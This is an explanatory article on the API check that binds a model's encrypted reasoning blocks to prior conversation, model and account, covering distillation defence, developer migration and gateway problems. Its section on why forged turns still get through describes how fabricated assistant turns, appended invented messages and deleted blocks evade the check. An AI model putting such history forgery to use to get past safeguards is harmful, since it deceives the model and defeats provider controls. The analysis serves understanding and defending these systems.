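A valid signature shows that Claude wrote a piece of reasoning, but not that the reasoning came from this conversation. For Anthropic's newer models, a feature called preserved thinking checks this too. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API ties each thinking block to the content before it and to the model that wrote it, and for some models also to the customer's account.

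The test of earlier content is called the prefix check. When a client returns a thinking block, the server checks whether the system prompt, the list of tools and every earlier message are the same as when Claude wrote the block. The hashes described earlier would be one way to do this. If *H* is the hash function, a block passes when

*H*(everything before the block now) = *H*(everything before the block when Claude wrote it).

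A change at any point therefore affects every block after it and none before it.

If a block fails, the API by default rejects the whole request with an error stating that the block "is bound to a different conversation". Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* warns that resending the same request doesn't help. The customer can instead tell the API to drop the blocks that fail. The request then succeeds, Claude answers without that reasoning, and the response lists the dropped blocks. Anthropic recommends this only as a stopgap because it can increase output tokens, probably because Claude has to work some things out again.

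If the model or account doesn't match, the API drops the block without charging for it and never returns an error. In general, newer and more capable models can read the blocks of older or smaller ones, but not the reverse. For example, Fable 5.2 can read Opus 5.5's reasoning on Anthropic's own API, but Opus 5.5 can't read Fable 5.2's. If a conversation moves from Fable 5.2 to Opus 5.5 and back, Fable 5.2 can use its old blocks again, provided the client has kept them.

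### One changed word in a four-turn conversation

Suppose a user asks Claude for help with a dinner, and Claude reasons before each answer.

| Turn | User | Reasoning | Claude's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What should I cook for six friends? | Block 1 | Mushroom risotto. |
| 2 | What else do I need besides the main ingredient? | Block 2 | Rice, stock, onions and parmesan. |
| 3 | When should I start cooking? | Block 3 | At half past six. |
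| 4 | Which wine goes with it? | | |

The fourth request contains all of this. Before sending it, the client changes "Mushroom" to "Seafood" in the first answer. Block 1 passes the check because it comes before the changed word. Blocks 2 and 3 come after it and fail, so the API returns an error.

If the client has chosen to drop failing blocks, Claude receives block 1 and all the messages, including the altered answer, which appears as an ordinary assistant message. Claude will probably recommend a wine for seafood. The API reports the two dropped blocks to the client, which already knows about the edit.

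Claude's reasoning about the wine becomes block 4, which the API ties to the altered conversation. In later requests, block 4 passes the check as long as the client keeps "Seafood". If the client restores "Mushroom", blocks 2 and 3 should pass again and block 4 should fail. The check therefore tests whether the history has changed since Claude wrote its reasoning, not whether Claude wrote the history.

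The effect of an edit depends on its position.

| What the client changes before the fourth request | Blocks that fail |
|---|---|
| The system prompt or list of tools | 1, 2 and 3 |
| The first question | 1, 2 and 3 |
| The first answer | 2 and 3 |
| The second answer | 3 |
| The third answer | None |

The last row follows from the rule that a thinking block depends only on what comes before it. Claude's latest answer comes after its latest reasoning, so a client can apparently rewrite that answer without failing the check. The client then has to keep the new version, because the next thinking block will depend on it.

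According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1*, a client can delete the oldest thinking blocks and keep the later ones. In the dinner conversation, deleting block 1 leaves blocks 2 and 3 valid, but deleting only block 2 makes block 3 fail.

### Distillation as the motive

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic introduced the check to make unauthorised distillation harder, according to its help-centre article *Preserved thinking* (separate from the technical page of the same name). Altering earlier turns is a common technique in unauthorised distillation campaigns, which often use thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic encrypts the thinking blocks, but a client could still change the conversation around them to get Claude to reveal its reasoning.

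Anthropic argues that a model trained this way can gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, weapons or other misuse. The company also has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models.

In September 2026, US security agencies accused Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web.

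Anthropic began with accounts created on or after 31 August, because it saw the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. For older accounts, the API recorded mismatches on Fable 5.1 but acted on them only if the customer asked. With Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic extended the check to every account.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Prefix check, new accounts | Prefix check, older accounts | Blocks tied to an account |
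|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Yes | No | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Yes | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | Yes | No | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | Yes | No | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Tying thinking blocks to an account prevents a distiller banned by Anthropic from moving its collected transcripts to a new account and having Claude read the reasoning there. It also protects privacy. A thinking block can contain personal information that isn't visible in the transcript, and someone who obtains a leaked transcript can't use their own account to extract it. Accounts within the same parent organisation can still read each other's blocks.

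Anthropic says the check is meant to make distillation campaigns more difficult, but doesn't give figures for how much distillation it has prevented. Distillers can still train on Claude's visible answers, and the check doesn't apply to older accounts using models before Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

### Why forged turns still get through

The option to drop blocks makes sense as a defence against distillation. Claude can't reveal reasoning that the API has removed, so Anthropic can let the client keep its altered text. The option would do little to protect against forged turns, because the forged text still reaches the model.

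The check also works only on turns that have a thinking block. In the mode that the newer models use, Claude decides whether a question needs reasoning, so a genuine assistant turn may not have a block. The API therefore can't treat a missing block as a sign of forgery. Anthropic's introduction to Fable 5.1 includes a sample request in which the typed assistant answer, a three-step plan for moving a database, has no thinking block. A developer can still send example answers or a transcript from another system in this form. An attacker can also send a fabricated agreement or hundreds of invented exchanges this way, though other safeguards may stop the request.

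A client can also add text to the end of a real conversation. If another company's model has answered one of the user's questions, Anthropic tells developers to append that answer as ordinary text, which keeps Claude's earlier reasoning valid. The text doesn't show whether a model or a person wrote it. In the earlier restaurant example, every thinking block would still pass if a client started with a genuine conversation, appended an invented message confirming that the visitor is a food inspector, and then asked for the cleaning records.

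Signing whole histories, as Microsoft proposed in 2025, would have caught this and the rewritten third answer in the dinner conversation. But a strict version would also have rejected the honest answer from another company's model.

The check catches some changes to earlier turns. If a visitor to an app edits an old message in their browser and leaves the thinking blocks in place, the app's request to Claude fails unless the developer has chosen the setting that drops blocks. But a visitor who knows about the check can also delete the blocks. Deleting them is harder while Claude is using tools, because the client then has to return the reasoning that goes with the tool calls. Anthropic's documentation allows the drop setting with no exception for forged text, so the developer can still choose to continue with an altered history.

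### What developers have to change

Anthropic advises developers to treat a conversation as append-only, adding to the end and never changing what is already there. Honest customers already had a financial reason to do this, because changing the system prompt makes the cached conversation unusable, as the documentation for Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, illustrates. On Fable 5.2, input costs $8 per million tokens at the ordinary rate and $0.20 from the cache, so a history of 100,000 tokens costs 80 cents uncached or 2 cents cached. With the prefix check, an edit can now also stop the request.

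Anthropic says client-side compaction is probably the most common reason software needs to change. Many clients shorten a long conversation by summarising the old turns and keeping the recent ones word for word. The recent turns may contain thinking blocks that Claude wrote after reading the full history, so replacing the old turns with a summary makes those blocks fail. In the dinner conversation, a client that summarised the first two turns and kept the third would lose block 3 or get an error.

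A client can avoid this by sending only a summary and the user's new message, since no old thinking blocks remain. But Claude then loses the exact wording of recent turns as well as its reasoning about them. Clients can instead let Anthropic's server do the compaction, which doesn't count as an edit. The server can keep the latest turns intact and prepare the summary while Claude continues working. The API can also clear old material itself, which helps clients that used a sliding window.

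This makes customers more dependent on the provider. Software that writes its own summaries can use them with any company's model, but OpenAI's compaction service returns an encrypted item, as a sample response in its API reference shows. The customer can't read that item or use it with another company's model.

Removing private information is also more difficult. Suppose a user pastes a password into their first message, and the developer later wants to delete it from the stored history. Changing the message makes every later thinking block fail the check. Anthropic tells developers to remove those blocks too, so Claude loses all its reasoning since the password appeared. Removing them would make sense even without the check, because Claude may have repeated the password in its reasoning, where the developer can't see it. Claude loses less reasoning if the password appeared later in the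 conversation, and almost none if it was in the latest message.

Other edits have more direct replacements. A developer who used to insert a reminder and delete it on the next request can use a temporary system message instead. The API also lets developers add or remove tools partway through a conversation without rewriting the original list.

Some changes aren't under the developer's control. A conversation may include the web address of an image. The check covers the image itself, so it fails if the address later leads to a different picture but passes if the same picture moves to a new address. Developers can also connect Claude to tools on other companies' servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. With Fable 5.2, if one of those companies changes its list of tools during a conversation, Anthropic treats the change as an edit. The developer can prevent this by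 freezing the list at the start.

A developer can find edits before they cause errors for users by running a test conversation with the drop setting on and checking which blocks the API reports. Customers who use Claude Code or Managed Agents don't need to do this, because Anthropic's software keeps the history intact.

### Routers and gateways

Many customers reach Claude through a gateway, a service that accepts requests in one format and forwards them to models from several companies. Gateways often spread traffic across different platforms and accounts, which can cause problems when a conversation contains encrypted reasoning.

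On 23 January 2026, before the prefix check existed, customers who mixed requests between Anthropic's own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI got invalid-signature errors, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026). Each platform worked by itself, so Anthropic advised customers not to mix them until it had a fix. The fix worked for new requests, but conversations that already contained replies from the affected hours could still fail if customers moved them to another platform, which would not have happened with plain text.

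Tying reasoning to accounts creates a similar problem for a gateway that spreads its traffic across several accounts. Claude's API drops the reasoning blocks it can't read and continues, which can make the next reply slower and more expensive. OpenAI's encrypted reasoning can cause an error instead, according to the Chinese gateway Poixe. Poixe spreads requests over several organisations' keys, so the second request in a conversation may go to an organisation that can't use the reasoning from the first. Poixe avoids the error by removing the encrypted reasoning from requests, so the model has to continue without it.

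In October, OpenRouter's *Claude Fable 5.1 Migration Guide* said that Anthropic's prefix check didn't apply to requests sent through OpenRouter, so edits that would fail on Anthropic's API would succeed there. By late November, OpenRouter had replaced this with a warning. Whether the check applies to Fable 5.1 now depends on which company's platform serves the request. Some platforms already return the error, and the others could start at any time. OpenRouter passes the error on to the customer and drops the blocks only if the customer asks. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic applies the check to every account, so customers should expect it wherever the request goes.

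The gateway LiteLLM also warns its users that rebuilding the system prompt or tool list during a conversation causes an error on new accounts. But a gateway can make such a change itself. Older Claude models on Amazon Bedrock rejected system messages in the middle of a conversation, so in July LiteLLM released a fix that moved those messages into the system prompt at the start. On a model with the prefix check, each new system message moved this way would change the system prompt and make every earlier thinking block fail the check, even though the customer had only added to the end of the conversation.
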